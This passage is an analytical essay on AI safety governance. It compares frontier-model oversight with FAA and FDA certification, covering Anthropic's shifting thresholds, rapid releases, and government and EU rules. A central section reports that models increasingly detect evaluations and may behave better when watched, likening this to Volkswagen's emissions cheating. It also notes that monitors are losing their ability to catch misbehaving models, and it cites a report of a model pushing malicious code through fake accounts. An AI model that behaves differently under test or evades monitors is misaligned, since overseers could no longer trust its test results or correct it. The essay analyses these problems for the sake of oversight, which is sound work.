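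Anthropic may be right about what pausing alone would achieve, but its old commitment was most valuable when keeping it would be expensive, and Anthropic removed it before that time came. Boeing also has competitors and could make a similar argument against any costly safety rule. It can't exempt itself, though, because the FAA decides whether the rule applies, and Airbus must also satisfy the FAA to sell to American airlines. Competition is therefore a better reason for rules that bind every developer than for letting each one revise its own.

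The policy soon changed again. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new versions of the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, and changes to the rules on redaction and review. Some of these changes may be improvements, but the certification basis for a large airliner normally holds for five years, and a manufacturer can't simply rewrite a requirement it finds inconvenient during that time.

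### No list of approved uses

Daedalean's runway network had a precise operational design domain, but nobody could write an equivalent for Mythos 5.2. In its announcement, Anthropic credits the model with large software migrations, three working electronic devices and solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes. The restrictions on Fable keep people from misusing it in biology and cybersecurity, but they don't define the conditions in which either version is reliable.

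A wide domain makes every test result less informative. Daedalean's engineers could look for gaps in their pictures, but Anthropic can test a model on thousands of tasks and still have no evidence about most of the jobs customers will give it.

### Small steps and short intervals

The developer also decides how to control later changes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and the one for Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and the 5.2 models followed on 9 November. The independent tester Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks that autumn.

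At this pace, developers are bound to reuse earlier evidence. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across its biology tests, and referred readers to the August risk report for its view of the danger from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend). Reusing evidence is efficient and often justified, but many modest differences can add up to a large one. Boeing persuaded the FAA not to pursue that possibility when the agency considered pilot training for the 737 MAX. The FDA addresses the problem by having each update compared with the original device as well as the latest version. A fixed numerical threshold would also reveal gradual drift, but Anthropic defines its main thresholds for weapons in words.

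Outside reviewers have trouble keeping up with new releases. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the risk report covered. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and it released Mythos 5.2 four days later.

### When the model suspects a test

An aircraft wing bends the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Frontier models, however, increasingly detect signs of a test, such as an implausible company name or a file that looks planted, and may act differently as a result.

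The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This makes it much harder to infer what the model will do in ordinary use, although the model may not have believed it was in a test whenever it considered the possibility, and a model that does believe this may still behave as usual.

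Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no sabotage. The true rate is then probably below 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 per cent, by the rule for failure-free trials. That assumes the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. If it behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, and it suspects this in 96 per cent of runs, only the other 400 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper limit is then 3 in 400, or 0.75 per cent. Over a million real tasks, that raises the limit from 300 acts of sabotage to 7,500. Even this limit may be too low, because the 400 runs are the tests that looked least like tests, not a random sample of real work.

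Running more tests of the same kind would not help if the model recognised those too and behaved differently during them. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only while it lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

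Anthropic measures how often a model's awareness of being tested appears to influence its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a method in which an investigator examines the model's internal activity and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of its behavioural audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema notes that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether the influence made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An authority would need that estimate before it could rely on the audit.

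People can explain the same good test result in two ways. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests. Training may have improved the models, or they may have noticed that they were being evaluated. The first explanation would be a reason to release them, while the second would mean that the tests had become less useful.

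OpenAI also says its newer models often recognise tests (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). It also monitors them during training and internal use. Evidence from real work should help, much as road measurements did with Volkswagen. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening too, some faster than AISI expected.

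Anthropic's August risk report lists undetected awareness of tests among its limitations. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may well spot gaps in an argument, but its opinion can't count as an independent check on whether models like it are trustworthy.

### What governments require

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* dates the suspension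 to 12 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

The government therefore has some power to refuse a release, more than METR or AISI has, but no public standard for using it. In November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The FAA's special conditions are public, so other manufacturers can see what they would have to meet. A developer preparing a new AI model has much less information about what the government will require, and the public can't tell whether officials allowed a release because the model was safe or for some other reason.

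The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, concentrates on who inside a company is responsible. Its chapter on safety separates four roles:

- Senior managers own the risks and have to manage them.
- A senior figure, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not also run the research or product development that creates the risk.
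- An assurance function, such as internal audit, checks whether the process is adequate.
- A board committee or similar body oversees the whole arrangement.

This addresses a weakness, because a manager whose bonus depends on a launch is a poor judge of whether the launch is safe. Developers also have to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. But the company can fill all four roles with its own people, and it doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. Boeing's delegated engineers at least acted on behalf of an authority that could withhold the certificate.

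### Flexible thresholds or outside approval

Developers have a good argument for flexible thresholds. A test that seems demanding when someone writes the rule may be trivial for a model six months later, and the rule may not cover new dangers. A company bound by an outdated test could delay a harmless model and release a dangerous one that passed. Outside approval would also take time. If each of Google's four models had needed its own 30-day review, reviewers would have needed several teams to fit 120 days of work into seven weeks.

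Critics reply that companies tend to loosen a flexible threshold when it would block a release. This can happen without bad faith. If an estimate is 1.97 and the threshold is 2, a company that wants to release its model may be too easily convinced by arguments for a lower number. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's decisions about small increases in risk as "ultimately a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how Anthropic would decide if a model were clearly dangerous and a competitor were about to release a similar one.

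Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. It argues for flexibility mostly in which tests to use, and outside approval would not require keeping the same tests for years. The FAA, for example, writes new requirements when a design doesn't fit the old ones, and still decides itself whether the design complies.
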